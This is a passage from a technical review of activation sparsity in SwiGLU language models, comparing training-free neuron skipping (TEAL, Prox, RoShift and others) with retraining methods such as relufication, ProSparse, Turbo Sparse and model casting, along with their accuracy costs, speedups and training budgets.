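| 40%, TEAL | 5.22 | 3.25 | 6.21 | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| 50%, TEAL | 5.43 | 3.50 | 6.67 | 4.30 | 5.31 |
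| 65%, TEAL | 6.62 | 4.28 | 9.06 | 6.29 | 6.23 |

At 50% sparsity, perplexity rose by 7% for Llama 2 7B, 14% for Llama 3 8B and 47% for Llama 3 70B. Liu and colleagues note that storing weights in fewer bits also harms newer models more, because they trained on more text. If the extra text also explains why sparsity harms them more, methods like TEAL may work less well as developers train on more data. But on question-answering and reasoning tests, both 70-billion-parameter models tolerated sparsity better than the smaller ones.

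These perplexities also depend on applying TEAL only to the second half of each prompt, which the researchers did because most of the damage came from the first few tokens. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied TEAL to every token. At 50% sparsity, Llama 3 8B's perplexity rose by 24%, though the test set-up differed in other ways too.

### Ranking neurons with a cheap copy of their weights

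Errors accumulate in TEAL because it first approximates the layer's input and then thresholds neuron outputs that are already wrong. The method in *Prox*, published in July 2026, uses approximate values only to choose neurons. It works in three steps:

1. The engine drops small values from the layer's input and computes rough gate and up values for every neuron, using copies of the weights stored in 4 bits.
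2. It multiplies them to get a rough output for each neuron, and selects the neurons above a cutoff.
3. It computes the selected neurons exactly, with the original weights.

The rough outputs only need to rank the neurons approximately correctly. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the neurons selected from rough outputs overlapped by 82% with those selected from exact outputs. When the researchers skipped the third step and used the rough values as the neurons' actual outputs at 70% sparsity, the model's average score fell from 68.6 to 44.3.

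The paper counts the cost of the rough pass against the savings. If the rough pass drops a share s₁ of the inputs and the engine skips a share s₂ of the neurons, the effective sparsity is

e = s₂ − (2α/3)(1 − s₁)

where α is the cost of using a 4-bit matrix relative to a 16-bit one, which the researchers set at one third. For an effective sparsity of 70%, they drop 70% of the inputs and skip 76.7% of the neurons.

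They tested ten models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, nine of which use SwiGLU, on six benchmarks. The following results are their scores averaged over the ten models. COUNTDOWN is the method that selects neurons by their up values.

| Feed-forward weights skipped | CATS | COUNTDOWN | TEAL | Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59.2 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 50% | 46.4 | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 30.7 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
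| 70% | – | – | 57.4 | 65.2 |

The unmodified models averaged 71.6. CATS and COUNTDOWN can't skip 70% of the weights, because each reads one of the three matrices in full. To skip 50%, they have to drop 75% of the neurons. CATS looks much worse here than in Lee and colleagues' own tests for that reason, and because the benchmarks are harder and include school mathematics.

Prox lost 1.7 points at 50% sparsity and 6.4 at 70%. The loss at 70% varied from 3.1 points for Qwen3-14B to 12.4 for Qwen3-4B. Skipping 70% of a SwiGLU model's feed-forward weights without retraining is therefore possible, but it still noticeably reduces quality.

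### Uneven budgets, shifting and rotation

Two other papers from 2026 try to reduce the damage at high sparsity. In *ActTail*, Hou, Song and colleagues (2026) set each matrix's sparsity from its weights alone. For each weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW and fit a power law to the large ones, with the density at eigenvalue λ proportional to λ^(−α). A small α means that a few directions carry much of the matrix's effect. They take this as a sign that the matrix has learned a lot, so they drop fewer of its inputs. Attention matrices tended to get less sparsity than feed-forward ones.

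| Weights skipped | Llama 2 7B, equal budgets | Llama 2 7B, ActTail | Llama 2 13B, equal budgets | Llama 2 13B, ActTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | 5.11 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| 60% | 5.94 | 5.86 | 5.15 | 5.14 |
| 70% | 9.35 | 8.09 | 6.88 | 6.25 |
| 80% | 36.37 | 28.43 | 29.66 | 17.76 |

ActTail lowers perplexity substantially only where the model is already badly damaged. At 80% sparsity, it cut Llama 2 7B's perplexity by 22%, but left it more than five times as high as the original model's. Hou and colleagues compared ActTail with a version of TEAL that applies the same sparsity to every matrix, so their results don't show whether it beats TEAL's greedy search.

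RoShift changes the values before dropping any. Because of SiLU's negative tail, a neuron's activated gate values tend to cluster around some number other than zero. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RoShift*, subtract each neuron's median, mᵢ, and correct for it afterwards. (This is a different group from PowerInfer's.) The layer's output becomes

y = Σᵢ (SiLU(gᵢ · x) − mᵢ)(uᵢ · x) oᵢ + Σᵢ mᵢ (uᵢ · x) oᵢ

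The second sum contains no activation function and the medians are fixed, so it equals Cx, where C is a d-by-d matrix that the engine can store in advance. The engine skips neurons in the first sum whose activated gate is close to its median. For Llama 3.1 8B, C has about 10% as many weights as the feed-forward layer. Shifting partly answers the objection that SiLU's negative tail adds up over thousands of neurons, because Cx retains each neuron's typical contribution and the engine drops only small departures from it.

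RoShift also rotates the input vector, which changes its coordinates but not its length, and applies the matching rotation to the weights so that their product stays the same. It uses a rotation that concentrates the input's effect in a few coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, half the coordinates accounted for 50% of the variation in the matrices' outputs before rotation and 95% after.

In tests of each component on that model with equal budgets, shifting helped more than rotation. The original model averaged 63.9 on 11 benchmarks.

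| | 50% of weights skipped | 60% of weights skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53.0 | 42.6 |
| Rotation only | 54.3 | 44.9 |
| Shifting only | 59.0 | 53.3 |
| Both | 60.4 | 57.1 |

Uneven budgets raised the score at 60% sparsity further, to 58.5. Across five models at that sparsity, RoShift lost an average of 3.4 points, while TEAL lost 6.7. However, the extra matrices increased peak GPU memory use for Llama 3.1 8B by 29%, which is a serious problem on a card that is already short of memory.

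### Critical sparsity in 13 models

Each of these methods drops different values, so it is hard to tell how much sparsity a model tolerates in general. Szatkowski and colleagues applied their top-p rule, which keeps only the largest values in a vector, to 13 pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They tested each kind of vector separately, and also tested the layer's input and the neurons' outputs together. The table gives the critical sparsity, which is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks.

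| Model | Neuron outputs | Gate values | Up values | Layer input | Input and outputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% | 34.6% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 50.8% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 28.1% | 30.9% |
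| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 25.5% | 37.1% | 35.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.3% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 17.2% | 29.2% | 42.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 25.9% | 35.5% | 40.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 39.6% | 43.5% | 39.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 37.3% | 43.1% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 48.0% | 52.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 54.1% | 58.9% |

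Neuron outputs tolerated the most sparsity in every model, and gate values the least in nine of the 13. But an engine that computes the neuron outputs in order to choose among them has already read two-thirds of the layer's weights. Converting critical sparsity into weights skipped changes the ranking:

| Values dropped | Weights skipped, Llama 3.1 8B | Weights skipped, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
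| Neuron outputs, after computing them all | 17% | 25% |
| Gate values | 19% | 35% |
| Layer input | 25% | 34% |
| Layer input and neuron outputs | about 39% | about 66% |

The last row is slightly too high if the layer's input is less sparse than the neurons' outputs, but it still helps explain why TEAL outperforms CATS. A perfect predictor of neuron outputs would do even better, at 52% and 74% minus its own overhead. Prox's rough pass is an attempt to approach those figures.

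Critical sparsity rose steadily with model size in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model tolerated more sparsity than its 7-billion one, and its 14-billion model more than its 32-billion one. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's depth and width don't grow in proportion. They expect frontier models to be even sparser, but the largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters.

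Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, also affects the critical sparsity of neuron outputs. It raised that sparsity from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and from 52% to 62% in Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it in four of the six Qwen models.

Critical sparsity may overstate how much sparsity a model tolerates, because skipping weights can damage a model in ways that raise its perplexity but barely change its accuracy. In an extreme case from *Prox*, Gemma 3 12B with 60% of its feed-forward weights skipped still scored 77.5 on the benchmarks, against 77.9 originally, but its perplexity rose from 7.4 to 946. The paper does not explain why perplexity changed so much more than accuracy.

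Szatkowski and colleagues also applied top-p inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses eight of its 128 experts per layer for each token. Average critical sparsity was fairly stable across layers, but it varied widely between experts in the same layer. The researchers plot these results without listing the values, and describe them as higher than in dense models in one place and comparable in another. Any such sparsity adds to the savings from routing. For example, if an engine could skip 60% of the neurons in the chosen experts, each token would use 2.5% of a layer's expert neurons instead of 6.25%.

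### Whether cutoffs carry over between tasks

CATS, TEAL and Prox all set their cutoffs on a small sample of general text. Szatkowski and colleagues doubt that these cutoffs suit every use, because they found that critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks. Easier tasks tended to tolerate more sparsity, but not always. They give exact figures by task for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that writes a whole passage at once and refines it in steps. The critical sparsity of its neuron outputs ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, to 83% on PIQA, a test of physical commonsense.

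*Prox* provides evidence that the cutoffs carry over reasonably well to other text. It set them on about 20,000 tokens of instructions and measured the resulting sparsity on five benchmarks. A target of 70% produced 68.3% on average, and a target of 50% produced 48.7%.

These findings are compatible because a cutoff can produce nearly the same sparsity on every task even though some tasks tolerate less sparsity than others. To protect the most sensitive task, a developer would have to choose a lower sparsity for all tasks or adjust the cutoff for each one. The mixture-of-experts model may be easier to configure, since its average critical sparsity was very similar across tasks.

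### Practical speedups

Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical speedup from these methods at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times. They note that speculative decoding offers speedups of up to four times without changing the model's output, and recommend using activation sparsity to supplement such techniques.

Newer results are somewhat better. Song and colleagues measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.7 times with RoShift at 50% sparsity on an RTX 5090. Prox's largest speedup is 1.99 times, for Mistral-7B at 70% sparsity on an A6000, a workstation GPU. Feed-forward weights make up about 80% of the data that model reads per token, so skipping 70% of them could speed it up by at most about 2.2 times. On an A100, which has faster memory, the speedup was 1.5 times for the same model and 1.2 to 1.6 times across all six models tested. TEAL was about as fast as Prox at the same sparsity, so Prox's advantage is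 mainly in quality.

A speedup per token may also overstate the time saved per answer. When Szatkowski and colleagues tested a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, higher sparsity tended to make its answers longer on a general-knowledge test, and some ran past the length limit.

### Choosing neurons afresh for each token

All these speedups come from models that fit entirely in GPU memory, so the engine can choose different neurons for every token. PowerInfer fixes in advance which neurons the GPU holds, so it also needs the active neurons to be mostly the same from token to token. Evidence that a SwiGLU model can skip 70% of its neurons for each token does not show this, because the remaining 30% could differ each time.

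TEAL is even further from providing a hot set, because it uses some of every neuron's gate and up weights for every token.

Xu and colleagues give some evidence against a fixed set. At each level of sparsity they tried, the share of neurons that stayed active for every token fell exponentially as the text grew longer. But this test is very strict, because a neuron that was active for 90% of tokens, independently each time, would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being active for 100 tokens in a row. Keeping such a neuron in GPU memory would still be very useful. The result therefore rules out a large group of neurons that are always on, but not a group that is on most of the time.

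Szatkowski and colleagues found that the set of active neurons in LLaDA-8B changed too much between refinement steps for an inference engine to reuse its earlier selection, except perhaps in the earliest layers. Models that generate one token at a time may behave differently.

The difference matters most when the CPU holds most of the model. If a SwiGLU model were 70% sparse with no skew and the GPU held 17% of its neurons, the CPU would have to compute 0.3 × 0.83, or 25%, of all neurons for each token, compared with 0.6% for OPT-30B. Still, 25% is less than a third of the 83% it would compute without skipping any, so an engine that could select neurons with little overhead would speed up such a model even if none of its neurons were hot.

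## The case for retraining SwiGLU models to make them sparse

A developer can replace SiLU in a SwiGLU model with a function that produces zeros, then train the model further until it adapts, instead of skipping neurons that are weak but nonzero. Researchers have made about 90% of a SwiGLU model's neurons inactive this way. The objections are that long training is expensive and that new training data can damage a finished model more than the sparsity does.

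### Replacing SiLU with ReLU

Relufication is the simplest method. Mirzadeh and colleagues applied it in two stages to Falcon-7B, which has ungated layers with GELU, and to Llama-7B, which uses SwiGLU. In stage 1, they replaced GELU or SiLU with ReLU and trained each model on 30 billion tokens of web text. In stage 2, which took 50 billion tokens, they also inserted a ReLU after the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors entering each attention and feed-forward layer. These extra ReLUs set some inputs to zero, so a machine can skip more weights, including some in the attention layers.

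| Model | Inactive neurons | Zeros in the feed-forward input | Billions of operations per token | Average accuracy, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, original | 1% | 0% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon-7B, stage 1 | 94% | 0% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon-7B, stage 2 | 95% | 56% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama-7B, original | 0% | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama-7B, stage 1 | 62% | 0% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama-7B, stage 2 | 65% | 67% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

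Scores on some tasks fell by more than the averages. In stage 1, Falcon's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell 5.3 points, from 74.5% to 69.2%. By the end of stage 2, Llama's score on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ had fallen 4.9 points, from 74.8% to 69.9%.

One apparent loss is much bigger, with Llama's published score falling from 69.9% to 55.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short text. The 69.9% is probably a misprint, because it would make the original model's nine scores average 69.9%, and the published average is 68.4%. A HellaSwag score of about 56% would match that average, and the real loss would then be about one point.

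The comparison with the original models also mixes two effects, because retraining both changed the activation function and added new data. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may account for part of the gap. When they fine-tuned Llama with different activation functions, every version scored about 35% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, which suggests that ReLU itself did little harm. However, random guessing scores 25% on that test, so the scores had little room to fall.

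A user could also save computation by choosing a smaller model. To compare the two options, Mirzadeh and colleagues applied stage 2 to OPT models, which already had ReLU in their feed-forward layers. The 6.7-billion-parameter version then needed 2.8 billion operations per token. They interpolated between the unmodified OPT models and estimated that an unmodified model needing the same computation would score over two points lower.

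### Why Llama stayed denser than Falcon

A relufied model's sparsity is the share of inputs to the activation function that are below zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted these inputs before and after stage 1 and found that their distribution barely changed shape. In Falcon, nearly all the inputs were already negative before stage 1, and GELU was already shrinking most of them close to zero. In Llama, more than a third of the gate values were positive, and they remained so after 30 billion tokens of training.

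A developer can therefore estimate the result before doing any training by running the original model and counting negative inputs. The difference between the two models is probably due in part to Llama's gates, which give each neuron a second way to keep its output small. The experiment can't confirm this because the models also differ in their pretraining.

If the distribution of gate values doesn't change, raising the cutoff should turn off more neurons. Only about 5% of Llama's gate values were above 1, so Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a "shifted ReLU", max(0, x − 1). They reported far higher sparsity than with plain ReLU, at about the same accuracy.

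### ProSparse: a penalty on activity

That result has been hard to repeat. In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024), a different group from PowerInfer's, reached only 69.6% sparsity with shifted ReLU on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 66.0% with plain ReLU. They used a shift of 0.1, which gave the best scores, so their test was milder than the original. But they also failed to reproduce the steady sparsity that Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported during training.

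Their own method changes the distribution of the neurons' outputs. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × (sum of |zᵢ| over all neurons and layers)

Here zᵢ is a neuron's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a ReGLU neuron with a positive gate value g and an up value u, |z| is g|u|. Lowering g by a small amount reduces |z| by |u| times that amount, however small g already is, so the penalty keeps pushing g down until it reaches zero and the neuron switches off. The effect of a penalty on z² would fade as the output shrank, leaving many small nonzero values.

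For LLaMA2-7B, the procedure had three steps:

1. Song and colleagues replaced SiLU with ReLU and trained on 10.5 billion tokens without a penalty.
2. They trained on another 24 billion tokens while raising λ in stages from 0.005 to 0.2. Within each rising stage, λ followed part of a sine curve, so it changed slowly at the beginning and end.
3. They raised the cutoff from 0 to 0.01, which turned off neurons with tiny positive gate values.

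The penalty accounted for most of the increase in sparsity, which was 88.1% before the third step and 89.3% after it. Increasing λ gradually also helped. A model trained with λ fixed at 0.1 was slightly less sparse (88.6%) and scored 36.3 on average, compared with 38.5 for ProSparse.

ProSparse scored no lower than the original LLaMA2-7B, which scored 38.0, but this may be partly because the retraining data included code, question-answering and instructions, which could raise scores by themselves. Comparing ProSparse with a version that used plain ReLU and the same number of training tokens shows how much the penalty lowered the score.

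| Retrained version of LLaMA2-7B | Tokens | Sparsity | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 34.6 billion | 66.0% | 41.4 |
| ProSparse | 34.6 billion | 89.3% | 38.5 |
| Plain ReLU | 89.1 billion | 64.9% | 41.5 |
| ProSparse, slower increase in λ | 89.1 billion | 88.3% | 40.7 |

The extra sparsity lowered the score by 2.9 points in the shorter run and 0.8 in the longer one. Going from 66% to 89% sparsity leaves about a third as many active neurons, so losing 0.8 points may be worthwhile for someone whose model doesn't fit on a GPU.

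Scores on some tasks fared much worse than the average. The shorter ProSparse run lowered LLaMA2-7B's BoolQ score from 76.0% to 62.5%. The model's reading comprehension average still rose slightly, because its score on TyDi QA, a multilingual question set, climbed from 36.8% to 59.8%. The larger LLaMA2-13B, which reached 88.8% sparsity after training on 134 billion tokens, lost only 3.6 points on BoolQ.

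The 89.3% figure is also an average over the mixture of training texts. Sparsity was 84% on Wikipedia and 98% on multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues suggest that text in rigid formats requires less varied knowledge, so the model can answer with fewer neurons. For ordinary prose, sparsity is probably closer to 84%.

To help developers choose λ, they fitted a curve to runs that ended with different penalties. For LLaMA2-7B, the sparsity in per cent was about

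100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76 λ^0.30)

for final values of λ of at least 0.01. The curve gives 79% at 0.01, 84% at 0.05 and 89% at 0.2, so each further gain in sparsity needs a much larger penalty.

### Turbo Sparse: ReLU on both values

A gate that outputs zero for two-thirds of tokens leaves the other third active, whatever the up value is. Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, a paper with the same lead author as PowerInfer's, use the up value as a second switch. Their function, dReLU, gives each neuron the output

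max(0, gᵢ · x) × max(0, uᵢ · x)

A neuron is now active only if both values are positive. If the gate value were positive for a third of tokens and the up value were independently positive for half of them, the neuron would be active for a sixth of tokens, and a layer of such neurons would be 83% sparse. However, a neuron can no longer subtract its column of output weights from the layer's output.

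To check whether this restriction does harm, Song and colleagues trained two models of 300 million parameters from scratch on 5 billion tokens. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text were almost identical, at 28.45 with dReLU and 28.48 with SwiGLU. When they kept only the 10% of neurons with the largest outputs, perplexity rose to 29.2 with dReLU and 112 with SwiGLU. These models are too small and too briefly trained to show whether larger ones would behave the same way.

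They then converted Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses two of its eight experts for each token. Both conversions used 150 billion tokens, mainly web text, with some scientific papers, books, mathematics and code. They trained the models on 64 A800 GPUs, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Training Mistral needs about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which would take those GPUs roughly a week at half the A100's peak speed.

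After conversion, on average 90% of Mistral's neurons were inactive, as were 85% of the neurons in Mixtral's chosen experts. Since Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts for each token, about 4% of its expert neurons are active at a time.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Converted | Mixtral-47B | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 61.4 | 62.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| Plausible endings (HellaSwag) | 83.3 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 85.2 |
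| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.7 | 63.9 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 44.1 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 56.6 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 79.2 | 76.2 | 83.4 | 82.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.2 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 68.5 |

Both converted models have higher averages than the originals, but the gains are weak evidence about the effect of sparsity. After the 150 billion tokens, Song and colleagues trained the models on instruction data that included mathematical word problems, which probably explains the ten-point rise on GSM8K. Excluding GSM8K, Mistral's average is 66.1 before conversion and 66.2 after. There is also no SwiGLU version trained on the same data for comparison, and such a model might have improved even more. The safest conclusion is that a model can remain useful at 90% sparsity and that any loss was small enough for better data to offset.

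### Model casting: choosing the sparsity in advance

The best-controlled evidence comes from a Meta paper dated December 2, 2026. In model casting, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, keep SiLU for positive inputs and output zero for negative ones:

f(x) = x · sigmoid(x) if x ≥ 0, and 0 if x < 0

A model pretrained with SiLU has adapted to SiLU's exact outputs. For an input of 1, SiLU outputs 0.73 and ReLU outputs 1, so switching to ReLU makes that gate's output 37% larger. The new function gives the same outputs as SiLU for all positive inputs, so the model only has to adjust to losing the outputs for negative inputs.

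The method also penalises the sum of the gate outputs, but adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, automatically. After each training step, it multiplies λ by 1.03 if the sparsity is below the target and divides it by 1.03 if it is above. λ starts at 0.001 and can grow tenfold in 78 steps. The developer can therefore set a target sparsity instead of guessing which λ will produce it.

In the main experiment, Lomeli and colleagues pretrained SwiGLU models with 0.81 billion parameters on about 80 tokens per parameter, then trained them on another 100 tokens per parameter. The control model kept SiLU and received the same extra training. Loss here is the negative log-likelihood on held-out text.

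| Function after the switch | Penalty | Sparsity | Loss | Rise in loss | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU (control) | No | – | 2.145 | – | – |
| ReLU | No | 76% | 2.159 | 0.65% | 1.4% |
| SiLU for positive inputs only | No | 69% | 2.153 | 0.36% | 0.8% |
| ReLU | Yes | 89% | 2.167 | 1.04% | 2.2% |
| SiLU for positive inputs only | Yes | 89% | 2.160 | 0.68% | 1.5% |

Casting to 89% sparsity raised the loss by almost exactly as much as plain relufication, which reached only 76%. Most of that advantage came from the penalty. The new activation function contributed less, since the plain-ReLU model with a penalty reached the same sparsity with a loss only 0.007 higher. That difference is probably real, because the loss of similar dense models varied by only about 0.002 between repeated runs.

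On 12 tests of language understanding, knowledge and coding, the cast model averaged 0.4 points less than the control. These tests are not very sensitive at this size, because the models score close to chance on the harder ones. In a larger model with 5.8 billion parameters, casting raised the loss by 0.54%, so the relative increase did not grow with model size.

Neither the penalty nor the new function works well alone. The penalty alone shrinks the outputs but switches few neurons off, and in these experiments it raised the loss more than casting did. The new function alone left 31% of the neurons active.

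Lomeli and colleagues also tried other functions, without a penalty. Shifted ReLU reached 78.5% sparsity, compared with 75.5% for plain ReLU. This small difference is another sign that longer training undoes most of the benefit of a shift. Squared ReLU reached only 40%, although it produces very sparse models when developers use it from the start of training. One likely reason is that its slope is close to zero for small positive inputs, so further training barely pushes them below zero.

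### Converting a finished model

Converting a model halfway through its training is easier than converting one that another company has finished, because the developer still has the original data. Lomeli and colleagues tested the harder case on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Switching the activation function without retraining raised the model's loss from 1.84 to 10.0. After 2.6 billion tokens of training, the loss had fallen to 1.90.

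The switch alone made 76.8% of the gate outputs zero. Without a penalty, the share was still 75.2% after training on about 100 tokens per parameter, which supports Mirzadeh and colleagues' finding that the distribution of inputs hardly changes. With a penalty and a target of 90%, the share reached 89.5%.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Loss on nine sets of text | Average, 12 tests | Average, three knowledge tests |
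|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.843 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Retrained with SiLU | 1.849 | 49.4 | 63.3 |
| Retrained, new function, no penalty | 1.854 | 49.0 | 64.3 |
| Retrained, new function, 90% target | 1.875 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

Making the model sparse lowered its average score by 1.6 points on the first group of tests and 0.7 on the second. The new training data lowered the averages more, by 2.5 and 8.5 points, even in the control model that kept SiLU. Coding scores fell the most. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the original model solved 39.6%, the control 23.8% and the sparse model 19.5%.

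Lomeli and colleagues compare the sparse model with the control, which is the right way to measure how much sparsity hurts performance. Someone deciding whether to convert Qwen3 would instead compare the sparse model with the original, and would see the MMLU score fall from 65.0% to 54.2%. Better data might prevent much of that drop. Turbo Sparse's Mistral kept its MMLU score, which suggests that a developer can avoid such a drop even without the original training data.

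Mixture-of-experts models were harder to cast. The researchers trained one with eight experts, two active per token, both with and without casting. A light penalty gave 59% sparsity inside the experts and raised the loss from 1.981 to 2.014. A 90% target gave 88.6% sparsity and a loss of 2.064, or 8.7% higher perplexity than without casting. That relative increase is about six times the one in the dense 0.81-billion-parameter model.

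Even so, casting saved computation more effectively than activating fewer experts. A model with one active expert and no casting had a loss of 2.073, slightly worse than the cast model with two, and needed more arithmetic.

### Keeping a model sparse in later training

Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions, which could undo the sparsity or expose damage that earlier tests missed. Song and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model lost considerable sparsity during this stage unless they kept the penalty. The model's average score was 44.7 with a penalty weight (λ) of 0.01 and 44.3 with 0.05, the value from the end of the earlier training.

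Lomeli and colleagues gave their 0.81-billion-parameter models 8,000 steps of instruction training. Afterward, the model made sparse with a 90% target scored 0.6 points lower than the dense model on the 12 tests, compared with 0.4 points lower before the training. In a test of following precise instructions, it satisfied 32.0% of the individual requirements, while the dense model satisfied 33.9%. The model with a 75% target matched the dense model on that measure.

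Storing the weights in fewer bits, another common step, did not increase the loss more in the sparse model than in the dense one. Moving to 8 bits raised the cast model's loss by 0.013 and the dense model's by 0.015.

### A cheaper gate

Without a predictor, the cost of computing the gate limits the savings in an ordinary gated layer to two-thirds of the work. Lomeli and colleagues designed a smaller gate, called LoPA, to raise that limit. Neuron i's gate value becomes

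± xⱼ + aᵢ · (Vx)

The matrix V compresses the layer's input from d numbers to d/8, and the engine computes Vx once for all neurons. Each neuron then needs its own row aᵢ of only d/8 weights instead of d. The other term is a single input value xⱼ, and the designers choose j in advance for each neuron. This term adds almost no overhead, but without it the compressed gate can depend on only d/8 independent directions in the input. In an experiment close to this size, leaving out xⱼ raised the loss from 2.151 to 2.167.

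The designers use the saved weights to add neurons, so the layer has as many parameters as before. In their example, a layer with 7,168 neurons grows to 9,787. They also apply SiLU to the up value, which improved models with the small gate but made little difference to ordinary ones.

A 0.81-billion-parameter model pretrained with this gate and then cast to 89% sparsity needed 5.8 times less arithmetic in its feed-forward layers than the dense control, while an ordinary cast model needed 2.5 times less. Its loss was 0.93% above the control's, compared with 0.68% for ordinary casting.

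That route requires pretraining with the new gate. The small gate is much less attractive for models that already exist. The researchers can convert an ordinary model by finding the small gate that best approximates its gate weights, but this removes 21% of the model's parameters and raised the loss by 2.2%. On Qwen3-1.7B, the converted version's loss was 1.937, against 1.875 for casting with the ordinary gate.

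Lomeli and colleagues measured these speedups on a model with 5.8 billion parameters, at 90% sparsity and one token at a time:

| What they timed | Ordinary gate | LoPA gate |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers on a GPU, 32-bit numbers | 2.06× | 3.31× |
| Feed-forward layers on a GPU, 16-bit numbers | 1.71× | 2.41× |
| Whole model on a CPU, 32-bit numbers | 1.53× | 1.88× |

The paper's headline speedup of 3.31 times leaves out attention and uses 32-bit numbers, which few people use to run language models. The 16-bit figures are more relevant to a GPU user, and the speedup for a whole model would be smaller still.

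### Compared with methods that need no retraining

To compare casting fairly with TEAL and top-p, Lomeli and colleagues gave the dense model the same extra training. They then raised the sparsity of TEAL and top-p until each had a loss of 2.154, matching a model cast with a 75% target. At that loss, casting reduced the arithmetic in the feed-forward layers by a factor of 2.0, while TEAL and top-p reduced it by 1.4. With the LoPA gate, the factors were 3.2 for casting and 1.3 for the other two.

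The gap widened with longer training. After the shortest run, TEAL and top-p reached a factor of 1.6. This fits the earlier evidence that models trained on more text tolerate less sparsity unless they have learned to be sparse.

The comparison favours casting in two ways. It is made at a loss of 2.154, only 0.4% above the dense model's, and training-free methods do relatively better when a user accepts a larger loss. It also uses TEAL only on the feed-forward layers, although TEAL can skip attention weights too. Neither is likely to reverse the result, but both could make the practical gap smaller than the one between 2.0 and 1.4.

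### What retraining costs

Dividing training tokens by parameters makes the methods comparable. For casting, the table gives both the training needed to return the loss to its value just before the switch and the full training schedule used to get the results above.

| Method and model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relufication stage 1, Llama-7B | 30 billion | 4 | 62% |
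| Relufication stage 2, Llama-7B | 50 billion | 7 | 65% |
| ProSparse, LLaMA2-7B | 35 billion | 5 | 89% |
| ProSparse, LLaMA2-7B, longer run | 89 billion | 13 | 88% |
| ProSparse, LLaMA2-13B | 134 billion | 10 | 89% |
| Turbo Sparse, Mistral-7B | 150 billion | 21 | 90% |
| Model casting, until the loss recovers | Depends on size | 30–55 | 89% |
| Model casting, full schedule | Depends on size | 100 | 89% |

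The training figures for casting and relufication are not directly comparable, though casting's is about ten times as large. Mirzadeh and colleagues stopped after a fixed amount of training, when Llama was still 1.3 points behind the original and only 62% sparse. Cast models took 30 to 55 tokens per parameter to regain all of the lost performance at 89% sparsity. Without the penalty, they recovered after 10 to 25 tokens per parameter, at 48% to 71% sparsity.

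The models also started with different amounts of training. Those that Lomeli and colleagues tested had been trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, and returning to their earlier loss took 38% to 69% as much training again. Llama-7B had been trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, and relufication added 3% to its training. Current models have usually been trained on far more tokens per parameter, and their earlier loss may be harder to regain. Qwen3-1.7B did not regain its earlier loss on the nine sets of text even after retraining on 100 tokens per parameter.

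A model that recovers its earlier loss can still be worse than a dense model given the same extra training, because the dense model would have kept improving. This is why the cast models were still behind their controls at the end.

A common estimate of training cost is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each weight takes part in two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For ProSparse on LLaMA2-7B, that gives

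6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (34.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

Song and colleagues report that training their 7-billion-parameter models took about ten days on eight A100s, or 1,920 GPU-hours. At peak speed, those GPUs could have performed 2.2 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so the estimate is plausible.

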